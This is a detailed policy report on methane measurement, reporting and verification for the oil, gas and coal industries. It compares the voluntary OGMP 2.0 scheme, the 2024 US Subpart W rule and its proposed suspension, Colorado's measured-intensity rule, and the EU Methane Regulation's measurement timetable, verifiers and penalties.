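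EDF also found that companies that stayed at Level 5 reported lower intensity in 2024, and took this as a sign that monitoring leads to repairs. That is plausible. Cheniere, for instance, reported a 69% decline at its liquefaction units after maintenance, and measured them again to confirm it. But only seven operators had at least half of their emissions at Level 5 in 2023, and 31 in 2024. With so few companies, one large release in the first year would be enough to make the second year look better.

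### Who chooses the methods, and who checks them

Companies have a lot of freedom to choose their methods at every level. UNEP argues that no single technology suits every site and that a fixed list would soon be out of date because instruments improve quickly. It relies on the comparison with site-level measurements to expose a bad choice. This is a good safeguard for assets at Level 5, but for the rest, an engineering calculation can remain in the inventory for years untested.

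The February guidance also weakened the comparison somewhat. It lets a company use the same technology for its source-level and site-level figures under certain conditions, including that the two rely on independent datasets. But independent datasets from one type of instrument can still share the same fault, such as the one Howard suspected in Allen's sampler.

Outsiders can check little themselves because UNEP publishes little data below the company level. Each company's factsheet gives its main types of source, its progress towards its target, and its total emissions by reporting level, split between operated and non-operated assets. Figures for individual assets and countries stay confidential unless the company agrees to release them. UNEP cites competition law as the reason, and says its staff compare company data with satellite observations, scientific studies and national inventories.

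Companies might not join without this confidentiality, but it prevents the kind of scrutiny that exposed errors in the American inventory. A research team that measures a basin from the air can't compare its result with what a member reported for that basin. The team would have to ask the company for its figures or trust UNEP to make the comparison.

UNEP describes its own review as independent assurance. The companies do not employ its staff, but UNEP recruits members and depends on their continued participation, so it has a reason not to be too strict. Its staff also need enough detail to judge a method. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative's *Documentation for OGMP 2.0 level 4 and level 5 methods* says that companies' plans had mostly described their methods in theory, and lists the information UNEP needs for a consistent evaluation. In November 2026, OGMP 2.0 published separate guidance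 on verifying Level 5 reports.

Some companies pay for outside checks. Researchers at the University of Texas reproduced the output of Cheniere's emissions model, and the consultancy ERM gave limited assurance of the company's report. EDF points out that ERM checked the reporting procedure but did not confirm the size of the emissions. Commercial certification of natural gas usually includes third-party verification but doesn't always require measurement, according to Earthworks' *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's calculations are correct even if the emission factor they use is inaccurate.

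### Joint ventures run by others

OGMP makes its members report on ventures they don't run, which few voluntary schemes do. Members often have trouble doing this because the operator may refuse to share its data or the contract may forbid it. OGMP therefore requires only "reasonable and demonstrable efforts". A member that explains what stopped it and how it is trying to get the data keeps its Gold Standard. Members can leave out ventures in which they own less than 5%.

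A stricter rule would punish companies for decisions they don't control, and might push them to sell their stakes to owners who report nothing. But the exception means a Gold Standard company can have large gaps in its report. Howell calls non-operated reporting "a defining but still underdeveloped element" of the partnership. A determined partner can do more. In North Africa, Eni and the national oil companies ran measurement campaigns at all of Eni's jointly operated activities.

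### The companies that don't join

More than half of the world's oil and gas production is outside the partnership, and participation varies by region. Folha de Pernambuco's *Emissões de metano não são medidas corretamente, alerta ONU* puts coverage at 88% of production in Europe, 48% in North America and 16% in Central Asia. Companies that expect to find a lot of methane have a reason not to join, so members' results can't be treated as representative of other companies.

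UNEP hopes that customers will put pressure on the others. OGMP's members supply about 90% of the LNG that Japan and South Korea import, and roughly 30% of the related supply had reached Level 5 in 2024. The IEA gives more credit to governments. Its *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports that company commitments to near-zero emissions now cover more than half of oil and gas production, but that these voluntary pledges alone cover less than 10% of production. The IEA concludes that most of the industry seems to be following governments.

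UNEP has since proposed that governments write the partnership's approach into law, and the EU already uses the levels in its methane regulation. UNEP's *A Blueprint for MRV* (2026) is a model for national rules on monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV). UNEP wants these rules to require that emission estimates be based on measurement and that reported figures be verified with empirical evidence. It distinguishes this from rules that only require companies to detect leaks. A company that surveys its sites with an infrared camera and repairs the leaks it finds will emit less, but neither it nor the regulator will know how much methane it still emits.

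## The United States: from Congress's order for empirical data to the proposed suspension, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which added Section 136, on oil and gas methane, to the Clean Air Act. The section provided $1.55 billion to help companies monitor and cut their methane emissions, and created a charge on emissions above set limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026), this was the first direct federal charge on greenhouse gas emissions.

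EPA would calculate the charge from companies' Subpart W reports, so Congress gave the agency two years to improve them. The reports had to be "based on empirical data" and reflect "the total methane emissions and waste emissions from the applicable facilities" (quoted in EDF's 2023 comments to EPA). EPA also had to let companies submit their own empirical data to show how much they owed.

### What EPA took "empirical" to mean

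A strict reading of the order could have required companies to measure every source. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2024) interpreted "empirical data" more loosely, to include direct measurements, leak surveys, readings of related quantities such as flow and pressure, and published data. Because many emission factors come from published measurements, a company could keep multiplying its equipment count by a factor from EPA's tables and still comply with the law.

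EPA argued that factors based on representative data can estimate a facility's emissions reasonably well. That is believable for equipment that behaves much the same everywhere, but hard to accept for sources where a few failures release most of the gas.

EDF had asked EPA to go much further and offer a measurement-based way of reporting, with emission factors derived from measurements of whole basins, so that reports would include the large and abnormal releases that Subpart W missed. EPA kept its source-by-source structure but let companies use advanced technologies such as satellites to help quantify some emissions, which it said was a first for Subpart W. It then asked the public how to go further. According to EPA's *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*, comments closed on 27 November 2024, three weeks after the election that changed the administration.

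### The new rule, source by source

EPA published the rule on 14 May 2024. For most sources, it added an option for companies to measure their emissions and kept an emission factor for those that don't.

| Source | Before | Under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large abnormal releases | No general category | A separate entry for each release of at least 100 kg of methane an hour |
| Flares | 98% of the gas assumed destroyed | 98%, 95% or 92%, depending on how closely the company monitors the flare |
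| Engines and turbines | No proper account of unburned methane in the exhaust | A test, the manufacturer's data or a factor for the type of engine |
| Pneumatic devices | Number of devices × factor | A flow meter, measurements at the vents or an inspection, or else an updated factor |
| Equipment leaks | Mostly counts × factor | Direct measurement or factors developed at the facility, or else an updated factor |

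EPA's category of "other large release events" covers well blowouts, leaks at the wellheads of gas storage fields and similar accidents. The company uses measurements or an engineering estimate to calculate how much gas escaped. A source that emits 100 kg of methane an hour releases 876 tonnes in a year. At 28 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of methane, that is about 24,500 tonnes, nearly enough on its own to reach the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold. In one day, the same source releases 2.4 tonnes of methane. The calculated total therefore depends heavily on when the release began, which the company often has to work out from pressure records or the date of its last survey.

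EPA had proposed much closer monitoring of flares. Companies would have had to track the flow of gas to the flare continuously, using flow meters or related readings, and determine its composition with continuous analysers or quarterly samples. After reading the comments, EPA dropped this and relied mainly on more cautious assumptions about how well flares burn. A company that has to assume 92% destruction instead of 98% reports four times as much methane from the same flare, which probably brings the average closer to actual emissions. But 92% is still a standard factor, so two flares in the same class get the same efficiency even if one burns far better than the other.

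The change for engines covered methane that EPA acknowledged its existing combustion methods did not account for. Gas-driven compressor engines don't burn all their fuel, and the unburned methane leaves through the exhaust, which engineers call combustion slip. An engine that takes in 200 kg of methane an hour and lets 2% through emits 4 kg an hour, or 35 tonnes a year. EPA also added engine crankcase vents, tanks of water that comes up with the oil and gas, drilling mud that gives off gas, and nitrogen removal units as sources.

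Pneumatic devices show most clearly how measuring differs from counting. The common intermittent type is designed to release gas only when it moves a valve, but EPA noted that these devices often malfunction and release gas while idle. Suppose a company has ten of them and the emission factor is 500 kg per device per year. If it counts them, it reports 5,000 kg a year. If it measures them, it might find that eight emit 100 kg each and two faulty ones emit 1,800 kg each, for a total of 4,400 kg. Repairing the two faulty devices would cut the measured total to 1,000 kg but leave the count-based total unchanged.

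Measurements also replaced some assumptions in engineering calculations. EPA had noticed that some companies calculated emissions from dehydrators using "worst-case scenarios" instead of actual operating conditions. Operators of large dehydrators must now measure some of the inputs to the software that calculates these emissions. These measurements may well lower reported emissions.

The 2024 rule also requires onshore producers to report most emissions by well, well pad or gathering site. Since 2010, they had been able to report a whole geological basin as one facility. Researchers who fly over a well pad could now compare their reading with the reported figure for that pad. They can't do this with OGMP 2.0's asset data, which are confidential.

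EPA raised its estimate of the extra labour cost of these requirements from $41.4 million a year in the proposal to $169.4 million in the final rule, and expected another $14.1 million a year for operation and maintenance. Together, these costs average about $60,000 a year for each of the 2,510 existing and 567 new reporters.

### How far the measurement studies moved the rule

EPA said it added the new sources partly because of outside evidence. It wrote that analyses for the national inventory and new atmospheric observations had made it aware of potentially significant emissions that it did not require anyone to report. It said the large-release category would "directly address the concerns identified by a multitude of studies" about super-emitters. It cited satellite observations of a well blowout, an aerial survey of super-emitters in California, and technical papers on how reliably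 aircraft detect and measure methane, including one on MethaneAIR.

Most of these works concern plumes from identifiable places. The basin studies had shown that the inventory was too low, but a blowout photographed by satellite was something EPA could define, set a threshold for and ask companies to report. In *EPA Finalizes Updates to Methane Reporting Requirements*, EDF linked the rule to the totals, welcoming it as an answer to underreporting and citing the 2018 study by Alvarez and colleagues.

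It is hard to say how much the studies could have done without Congress, because EPA had already proposed changes to Subpart W on 21 June 2022, eight weeks before the president signed the Act. Those changes were also meant to close gaps in the data. But ten years had passed since the Colorado tower study, and an agency can leave a proposal unfinished for a long time. The studies seem to have shaped what EPA changed, and the Act made EPA finish the changes by setting a deadline and giving it a reason to get the totals right.

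### What a reported tonne would cost

Until 2022, a company that reported more methane risked embarrassment but was not charged for it. Under section 136, it would at first pay $900 for each excess tonne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2025). The Act then raised the rate in two steps to $1,500.

A facility pays only if its Subpart W emissions exceed 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and only on methane above an allowance. As a share of gas sold, the allowance is 0.2% for production, 0.11% for transmission and 0.05% for other segments, such as gathering. City distribution networks are exempt.

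Suppose a producer sells 500,000 tonnes of gas a year and has an allowance of 1,000 tonnes of methane. If it reports 1,300 tonnes, it pays for the 300 above its allowance, or $270,000. If better methods then show that it emits 2,600 tonnes, it pays for 1,600, or $1.44 million. Its reported emissions double, but the charge rises more than fivefold because the allowance stays the same.

The charge would have reached only part of the industry. EPA estimated in 2024 that 2,112 facilities in the covered segments had reported for 2022. Of these, 954 exceeded 25,000 tonnes, about 507 of those exceeded their allowance, and about 364 would still owe money after owners offset emissions among their own facilities. The Congressional Research Service puts the methane subject to the charge at about 20 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent (roughly 0.7 million tonnes of methane), which would have cost the industry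 about $640 million at the starting rate. EPA based the facility counts on reports made with the old methods. If the new methods raise reported totals, more facilities would owe money, and those already above their allowance would owe more.

A company that maintains its equipment well could also gain from the connection between reporting and paying, because it could measure its emissions, report less than the standard factors give and pay less. This gives companies a reason to repair leaks, which fixed factors do not, and is presumably why Congress insisted that they be allowed to submit their own data.

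But when companies can choose between methods, they can pick whichever gives the lower number, as they could for open-cut coal mines in Australia. EPA limited this by requiring companies to use certain data they already collect, for example in leak surveys under its separate emission standards. Companies still had some incentive to choose the method with the lower result, because measurement remained optional for many sources.

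### Outsiders' detections

EPA finalised those emission standards in March 2024. They tell companies how to control methane, whereas Subpart W tells them how to report it, and they contained the Super Emitter Program, which gave outside measurements a legal effect. A briefing in the National Law Review (2026) describes how the programme was to work:

1. EPA certifies outside groups that can detect methane remotely, for example with satellites or aircraft.
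2. A certified group that detects a release of at least 100 kg an hour from an oil or gas facility may report it to EPA.
3. EPA reviews the report and notifies the operator that seems responsible.
4. The operator has to investigate, tell EPA what it found and, in some cases, correct the problem.

If the release meets the definition of a large release event, the company also has to include it in its annual Subpart W report. Before this programme, an aerial survey could change a national emission factor several years later, if EPA found a way to use it. Under the programme, a single detection would lead an operator to inspect a particular tank or flare, and could add tonnes of methane to the company's reported emissions.

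The programme would have caught only the largest releases, and ground monitors and aerial surveys give different estimates of how much of the methane comes from them. On either estimate, the programme could supplement better calculations at ordinary sites but not replace them.

EPA, under a new administration, has since raised a different objection, that there is "insufficient evidence of the nature and duration of super-emitter events". A satellite pass shows only what a site emits at one moment. That would be a strong argument against charging an operator for a year of emissions based on one reading, but it is a weaker argument against asking the operator to investigate, since the operator has the logs needed to work out how long the release lasted.

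### What the industry asked for

Companies worried early that their reported emissions would jump. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that at a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the revised rule a "major PR headache" because companies would have to report previously unreported emissions. The article draws on public comments and on documents that campaigners and researchers obtained under freedom of information law. It appeared on DeSmog, a site openly critical of the fossil fuel industry, but it quotes the companies' own words at length.

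Predictions of the increase varied. One consultant said in 2025 that some companies could see their reported methane rise four to ten times. Another told a gas conference in spring 2026 that the new requirements would add roughly 16%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is for the worst-affected companies. In July 2026 EQT, a major gas producer, said the revised rule was one reason its reported methane emissions had risen in 2025.

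Industry groups sued over the rule before it took full effect, and that case is on hold. They also lobbied EPA to change the methods. In January 2025, the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, asked the incoming administration's EPA team for "increased use of facility- and company-derived emission factors and advanced methane measurement technologies". Santarsiero treats this as a request for looser rules, which it could be if companies choose which sources to measure and nobody checks the results. But OGMP 2.0 also asks for company-specific factors at Level 4, and EDF had asked EPA for a measurement-based option. EDF wanted measurements of whole basins, which would include failures nobody had listed, while a company can develop a factor from equipment that happens to be working.

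Smaller producers objected to the expense. The Independent Petroleum Association of America argued that thousands of its members would have to spend significant sums just to confirm that they fell below the reporting threshold, and that the rules could make low-producing wells unviable. The cost per barrel is higher for smaller producers. But according to studies that Santarsiero cites, low-producing wells produce around 6% of US oil and gas and emit about half of the industry's methane, so a rule that left them out would miss a large share of emissions.

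When EPA moved to scrap the reporting programme itself, most of the large companies and associations objected. The American Petroleum Institute, the American Gas Association, ExxonMobil, Shell and the US Chamber of Commerce all urged EPA to "improve the program rather than suspend it". They had good commercial reasons. The gas utilities use EPA's data to show investors that their emissions have fallen. Companies need the figures to support claims for tax credits, such as those for carbon capture, and to satisfy foreign buyers. A single federal report also costs less than a different one for each state.

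But Continental Resources, an oil producer, and a trade association linked to its founder wanted the programme abolished, and the Ohio Oil and Gas Association wanted it to become voluntary. The American Exploration & Production Council, which represents independent producers, changed its position on the Super Emitter Program. In May 2024 it told EPA that the programme served "an important function", although it objected to the duties to repair and report. A year later it recommended removing the programme or making it voluntary.

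The large companies' position was consistent, though self-interested. They wanted an official emissions number that customers and investors accept, and more say in how it was calculated. The 2024 rule threatened their influence over the methods, while a repeal would have left them without an official number.

### From the charge rule's repeal to the proposed suspension

The charge was rolled back first. EPA had issued the rule implementing it on 18 November 2024. In February 2025 Congress passed a joint resolution cancelling the rule, as it can do with recent regulations, and President Trump signed it on 14 March. EPA may not issue another rule in substantially the same form unless Congress allows it, although section 136 still requires the agency to collect the charge. A budget law of 4 July 2025 then delayed the charge, so that it first applies to emissions in 2034 instead of 2024.

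EPA used this delay to argue that it no longer needed the reports. Its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), published on 16 September, proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for every other industry and for city gas distribution. Companies in the rest of Subpart W would owe no reports for any year before 2034. EPA reasoned that the law requires these data only for the charge. EPA can also collect information for particular purposes, such as setting standards, but it said it had shown no clear intention to use the data from many sources for those purposes. It also cited cost, estimating that the full proposal would save companies $303 million a year.

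The argument has a gap because, although Congress had postponed the charge, it had not told EPA to stop collecting reports and had ordered the agency to make them accurate. The Congressional Research Service also notes that if EPA suspended reporting, the charge could not take effect until the agency lifted the suspension. Lawyers expect any final rule to end up in court.

EPA suggested that other agencies could find more efficient and perhaps more accurate sources of data. That is possible for national totals, which aircraft and satellites can estimate, but much less likely for individual facilities, since a voluntary scheme covers only those that join. The University of Texas is developing a voluntary scheme, Open GHGRP, as a stopgap.

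EPA received more than 50,000 comments and twice postponed the reporting deadline, which gave it more time to decide. Companies normally report the previous year's data by 31 March. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), published in February, gave them until 30 October 2026 to report their 2025 data and said that the agency expected to finish the main rule by July. EPA missed that date, and on 14 October it moved the reporting deadline again, to 10 March 2027.

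EPA said it needed the second delay because it required more time for the comments and could not get its electronic reporting system ready, according to the National Law Review. The second reason is surprising because EPA had run the system for over a decade, but it had lost nearly a quarter of its staff and reorganised the office in charge. This time it skipped the usual public consultation. EDF and the Environmental Integrity Project, another campaigning organisation, challenged the extension on 22 October in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

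Two senators also opposed the proposal. Kevin Cramer, a Republican from oil-producing North Dakota, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, urged EPA to withdraw it because of its effects on investment in carbon capture and on energy exports. Lee Zeldin, who heads EPA, reportedly indicated in October that the agency had not decided what a final rule would cover.

In a separate proposal announced on 27 October 2026, EPA would rescind the Super Emitter Program, which it had already delayed to 22 January 2027. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns and says that operators already have other ways to find and fix large releases. EPA also questions whether the Clean Air Act allows third parties' reports to set off investigations. According to Holland & Knight's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions To Oil And Natural Gas Methane Standards* (2026), the repeal would extend to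 two older sets of standards, removing the programme entirely from federal rules.

EPA set a comment deadline of 16 December, five weeks before the programme is due to start, so the programme could briefly come into force unless EPA postpones it again. A court might also bring it back sooner, because campaigners have challenged the earlier delay. Duane Morris' *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026) reports that the three judges who heard the case on 14 October were sceptical of EPA's reasons but also pressed the campaigners.

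### What happens to the data

The 2024 rule and the duty to report under it remain in force for now. Because of the delays, there is still no national set of reports with which to judge the rule. Companies could choose to use some of the new methods for their 2024 emissions, but those that did were self-selected, and the large-release category didn't yet apply. 2025 is the first year in which everyone had to follow the whole rule.

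EPA usually publishes the data seven to eight months after the reporting deadline, so figures filed by 10 March 2027 may not be public until October or November of that year. If EPA finalises the suspension as proposed before the filing deadline, companies would never have to file reports for 2025. Many have presumably done the work already, since the rule applied throughout that year, but they could keep the results private.

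Without the 2025 reports, nobody outside the companies can check whether the new methods bring reported emissions closer to measured ones. An industry-wide rise of about 16% would leave most of the gap with the aerial surveys unexplained and suggest that EPA's source-by-source approach still misses the failures that matter most. A doubling would strongly support the rule, especially if large release events accounted for much of it. The site-level data could also show where the remaining difference lies.

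A long suspension would also weaken the charge if it returns. The last reports, for 2024, were due on 30 May 2025, and the next would cover 2034 and be due in March 2035. Companies would resume reporting after a gap of about ten years, just as each tonne began to cost money. EPA would have only old figures, mostly from the earlier methods, to help it spot implausible new ones. The national inventory would also lose the company reports it draws on.

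The 2025 reports are now due on 10 March 2027 and the 2026 reports three weeks later, on 31 March. EPA will probably have to either extend both deadlines or decide on the proposed suspension. The National Law Review briefing advises companies to keep collecting data in the meantime.

### Colorado's measured intensity

Some states have their own requirements, and Colorado's go furthest towards measurement. In 2021 the state limited how much greenhouse gas, including methane, oil and gas producers can emit per barrel of oil equivalent. A rule adopted in 2023 requires them to verify this emissions intensity with measurements. Producers can run their own measurement programmes with the state's approval, or adjust their inventories by a default factor that the state derives from measurements.

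Suppose a producer calculates emissions of 10,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for 2 million barrels, or 5 tonnes per thousand barrels. If the state's factor is 1.4, the producer's verified intensity is 7 tonnes per thousand barrels. If the limit is 6, the producer would have passed on its own calculation but fails on its verified intensity.

The default factor scales up a whole total because measurements show that the total is too low, something EPA always refused to do with its inventory. The factor doesn't identify which tank the producer should repair, but a limit on a company's overall intensity depends on the total. A producer that thinks the factor is unfair to it can measure instead. The weakness is again that producers choose the method, since cleaner producers have the most reason to measure.

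National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) lists Colorado among the states whose reporting programmes would survive a repeal of the federal rule, while New Jersey's duties for gas utilities could lapse because they refer directly to EPA's methods. Colorado had long relied on EPA's electronic system to collect its reports. When that system was not ready for the 2025 data, the state wrote its own workbooks and reporting form and kept its deadline of 2 October 2026. It is not yet clear how much the measurements have changed the intensities Colorado's producers report.

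## What the 2024 EU Methane Regulation requires operators to measure

While EPA was revising its emission factors, the European Union was turning OGMP 2.0, a voluntary scheme it had helped set up, into law. In its Methane Strategy of October 2020, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, promised to propose compulsory measurement, reporting and verification of all energy-related methane, building on the scheme. It did so on 15 December 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in November 2023. Every member state except Hungary backed the text in the final vote on 27 May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Regulation on reduction of methane emissions in energy sector published in Official* (2024).

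*Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) came into force on 4 August 2024. It applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to turn it into domestic law (Linklaters, *Official publication of the EU Regulation on the reduction of methane emissions*, 2024).

### How much the measurement studies mattered

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) made the case for the law. EU countries had reported 3.1 million tonnes of methane from energy for 2019, often using Tier 1, the crudest method. Eleven countries used only Tier 1 for gas transmission and storage, and most used it for oil. In an industry survey, 6 of 11 gas distribution companies and 10 of 29 transmission companies did not quantify their leaks.

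The Commission wrote that, according to certain studies, such figures were significantly underestimated. But the measured gap it cited, the 60% that Alvarez and colleagues had found, was for the United States. For Europe it pointed to infrared camera footage, which proves that sites leak but not that the national totals are too low. It also acknowledged that default factors could be too high or too low. The results of the Romanian campaign, which found about two and a half times the reported emissions, appeared only in 2023.

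The European Commission therefore based its case mainly on uncertainty about emissions. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)805* (2021) objects that default factors leave doubt about the "precise origin, frequency and magnitude of emissions", and a recital in the final law uses almost the same words. This is a weaker claim than the American studies made, but a reasonable one for a region with few measurements of its own.

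According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Commission's internal review board rejected the first draft of the impact assessment and approved the second with reservations. It asked for solid evidence that companies failed to act because they lacked information, since they could avoid much of the methane cheaply. The request was reasonable, because a company that ignores a leak it knows about won't repair it just because it gets a better estimate. In the final assessment, the Commission conceded that companies may repair only dangerous leaks and spend the rest of their money on more profitable projects. The law therefore requires operators to repair leaks as well as measure emissions.

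Missing data are also why the law sets no percentage reduction target. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on reducing methane emissions in the energy sector* says that a binding target first needs a reliable baseline, which did not exist. The Commission instead chose leak surveys and limits on venting and flaring, which it expected to prevent about 706,000 tonnes of emissions in 2030, beyond the reductions it already projected.

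Climate policy was another motive, because the EU had committed to cutting net greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The EU and the United States also announced the Global Methane Pledge in September 2021. Its participants aim to cut worldwide methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030 and promise to move towards the best available inventory methods. The pledge may have helped the proposal, but it can't have been the origin because it came eleven months after the Strategy.

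The gas crisis of 2022 came later still, when the proposal was already before Parliament. The recitals mention energy security but not the crisis. The crisis may have influenced the exceptions, which let a company delay a repair that would seriously worsen the gas supply and bar authorities from imposing penalties that would endanger it.

### The timetable in Article 12

Article 12 requires oil and gas companies to move from emission factors to reconciled measurements between August 2025 and August 2028. The deadlines are later for non-operated assets, which a company partly owns but another company runs.

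| Deadline | Operated assets | Non-operated assets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Estimate for every source, generic factors allowed | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Source-level quantification | – |
| 5 February 2027 | Site-level measurements added | Source-level quantification |
| 5 August 2028 | – | Site-level measurements added |

After a company submits its first report with site-level measurements, further reports are due by 31 May each year. Every report covers the last calendar year for which data are available.

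A company reports its share of the emissions from an asset it doesn't operate, unless the asset already appears in an operator's report. If it owns 30% of a platform that emits 400 tonnes of methane a year, it reports 120 tonnes and names the operator. Few non-operated assets in the EU should need this separate reporting, because a platform's operator falls under the same law as its partners. UNEP makes this point in its advice to governments and suggests that a regulator may not need separate deadlines for operated and non-operated assets.

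The timetable follows OGMP's Levels 3, 4 and 5, but the duties are stricter. The Gold Standard's allowances let a company leave about a third of its operated emissions below Level 4, and Article 12 has no equivalent. National authorities must also publish each report within three months, including the type and location of the sources. A company can withhold trade secrets but has to say what it left out and why. Researchers who fly over a European gas plant should therefore be able to look up what its operator reported, which they cannot do under OGMP.

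### What counts as measurement

The 2024 EU Methane Regulation defines direct measurement as measuring a source's emissions with a device capable of doing so. Quantification is a broader term that includes direct measurement and, where that isn't feasible, simulations and detailed engineering calculations.

The law also distinguishes generic emission factors, which come from databases or inventories and have not been checked by direct measurement, from specific factors, which come from direct measurements of the same type of source. Companies could use generic factors in their first report. From the second report on, a company that can't measure a source directly has to use a specific factor based on source-level quantification or sampling.

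Nobody can dig up a whole network of buried city gas pipes to measure it, so a company measures sample sections. For example, a company with 1,000 km of plastic pipe and 200 km of old cast iron might find average methane emissions of 20 kg per km a year for plastic and 500 kg for iron. It would then report 20 tonnes for the plastic and 100 tonnes for the iron, or 120 tonnes in all. If it replaced half the iron with plastic, the reported figure would fall by 48 tonnes. But if a digger cracked an unsampled pipe, the figure would stay the same, as it would with a generic factor.

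The law doesn't define "feasible" or "possible", so a company has some room to decide that it can't measure a source and to simulate it instead.

### When the two figures disagree

Companies can take site-level measurements from vehicles, drones, aircraft, boats or satellites, or with networks of fixed sensors. For pipelines, they measure segments of the network. They then compare the result with the sum of their source-level figures. If the difference is statistically significant, the company must:

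1. tell the national authority before the end of the reporting period;
2. look for the cause, including errors in either method and in scaling up the results;
3. consider taking further measurements;
4. correct either figure where appropriate, and report its findings by the next reporting period at the latest.

The authority can demand more information or further action if it finds the explanation inadequate. At the compressor station described earlier, the inventory gave 180 tonnes and the drone survey gave 300. The operator would have to tell the authority about this gap before finding the open vent. Under OGMP, only UNEP's reviewers would see the gap.

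Article 12 doesn't specify how to test for statistical significance or how often to visit a site, so an imprecise survey can still miss a discrepancy, as under OGMP. The EU left such details to technical standards. Until these apply, companies may follow OGMP guidance on measurement, but only documents approved by 4 August 2024. This excludes the February 2026 guidance, which allows companies to use one technology for both figures.

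### Leak surveys and old wells

The Regulation also requires companies to survey their equipment to find and stop leaks quickly, not to quantify them. In the more sensitive type of survey, above-ground equipment needs repair if it leaks at least 1 gram of methane an hour (just under 9 kg a year) or if the detector reads at least 500 parts per million. The second threshold is a concentration, so a crew can know that a valve needs repair without knowing how much it emits. The company has to attempt the repair within five days and finish it within 30, with exceptions for reasons such as safety or missing parts.

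The regulation sets separate deadlines for inactive and plugged wells. Member states had to list these wells by 5 August 2025, though countries with at least 40,000 of them can complete their lists in stages until 2030. The first reports quantifying emissions from inactive and temporarily plugged wells were due on 5 May 2026.

### Coal mines

Coal was the largest single source of methane in the EU's energy inventory, and underground mines emitted 828,000 of the roughly one million tonnes reported for 2019. Methane can explode, so mines already monitor their air for it continuously. This made it easier to require measurement from the start instead of first allowing generic emission factors.

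An underground mine must measure every exhaust ventilation shaft continuously, with at least one reading a minute. The error may not exceed 5% of the reported amount or 500 tonnes a year, whichever is lower, so the 500-tonne cap applies only to shafts that emit more than 10,000 tonnes a year. The instruments must run for more than 90% of the monitoring period, not counting repairs and recalibration, and the mine can fill gaps in proportion to the readings it has. It also reports monthly samples, which the verifier can compare with the continuous readings. Stations that drain gas from the coal seams must continuously measure what they vent and flare.

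At surface mines, methane seeps out over a wide area, and companies rarely measure it even though the technology exists. The EU accepted this and requires mines to establish emission factors specific to each coal deposit every quarter. Companies can derive these factors from the gas in drilled samples, much as Australian open-cut mines do under Method 2, but the samples may be unrepresentative, as they may be in Australia. The coal rules include no site-level check that would reveal this error. The risk to the EU total is limited, since surface mines reported only 166,000 tonnes of methane.

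An underground mine's measured emissions can also determine whether it may legally vent methane. Under the 2024 text, a mine that emits more than 5 tonnes of methane per thousand tonnes of coal may not vent through its shafts from 2027, unless it mines mainly coking coal (for steelmaking) or faces an emergency. The limit drops to 3 tonnes in 2031. A mine that produces 2 million tonnes of coal can emit 10,000 tonnes of methane before the 2027 ban applies. At that level, the permitted error of up to 5% amounts to as much as 500 tonnes, so an operator near the limit would benefit from an instrument that reads slightly low.

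Closed mines continue to release gas. Since 5 May 2026, the responsible companies or governments have had to measure emissions from underground mines that stopped production after 3 August 1954. Shafts and pipes that emit more than half a tonne a year need equipment that takes readings at least hourly. Authorities can exempt mines that have been fully flooded for ten years.

### Verifiers, inspectors and fines

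An oil or gas company's Article 12 report needs a statement from an independent verifier, starting with the report due in February 2027. Coal mines have needed one since their first report in August 2025, and the reports on inactive and temporarily plugged wells due in May 2026 also needed one. A verifier is usually a firm approved by a national accreditation body, although member states may also authorise individuals. It can't own an operator, belong to one, or have other ties that could affect its judgement.

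Verifiers check the choice of emission factors, the calculations and sampling, the risk of improper measuring, and the company's quality controls. Where relevant, they also visit sites, sometimes unannounced. They may approve a report only if they have "reasonable assurance", a stronger standard than the limited assurance Cheniere obtained from its auditor. If the report fails, the company has to revise it. But verifiers don't have to take their own measurements, so they could miss a sampler fault like the one Howard described.

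National authorities had to complete the first round of routine inspections by 5 May 2026. They must return at least every three years, or within ten months of finding a serious breach. Inspectors can measure emissions themselves. Anyone can file a complaint, and the authority must investigate within ten months if the evidence is sufficient. A campaign group with an infrared camera can therefore file a complaint without the certification that EPA's Super Emitter Program required.

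Each country sets its own penalties within common limits. Fines must at least remove the economic benefit of the breach and rise for repeated serious breaches, up to 20% of a company's annual turnover. The Regulation lists failing to submit a verified report as an infringement. It doesn't list reporting a figure in good faith that later turns out too low, though countries can add infringements of their own. Unlike the American charge, the Regulation puts no price on each reported tonne of oil and gas methane, so companies have less to gain from choosing the method that gives the lowest number.

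### The first reporting rounds

Companies had to start reporting whether or not the technical rules were ready. The law sets no deadline for the measurement standards, which the Commission first has to request from European standards bodies. Until those standards exist, companies follow "state-of-the-art industry practices" and tell the verifier which methods they used, so the verifier has to judge the report largely by methods the company chose. This was an immediate problem for coal, because verified reports were due in August 2025 and no EU or international standard for reporting coal methane existed when the law passed.

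There could also be too few accredited verifiers in 2027, when oil and gas companies first need them for their Article 12 reports. A company that can't find one can't submit a complete report, and the lack of verification is itself an infringement.

Member states were supposed to name their competent authorities by 5 February 2025, six months before the first reports. By spring 2026, the European Commission had published a list of authorities and created an expert group where they discuss how to apply the law. The legal deadline for its public database of methane reports was 5 February 2026, but the Commission was still finalising the design that spring and planned to launch the database in September.

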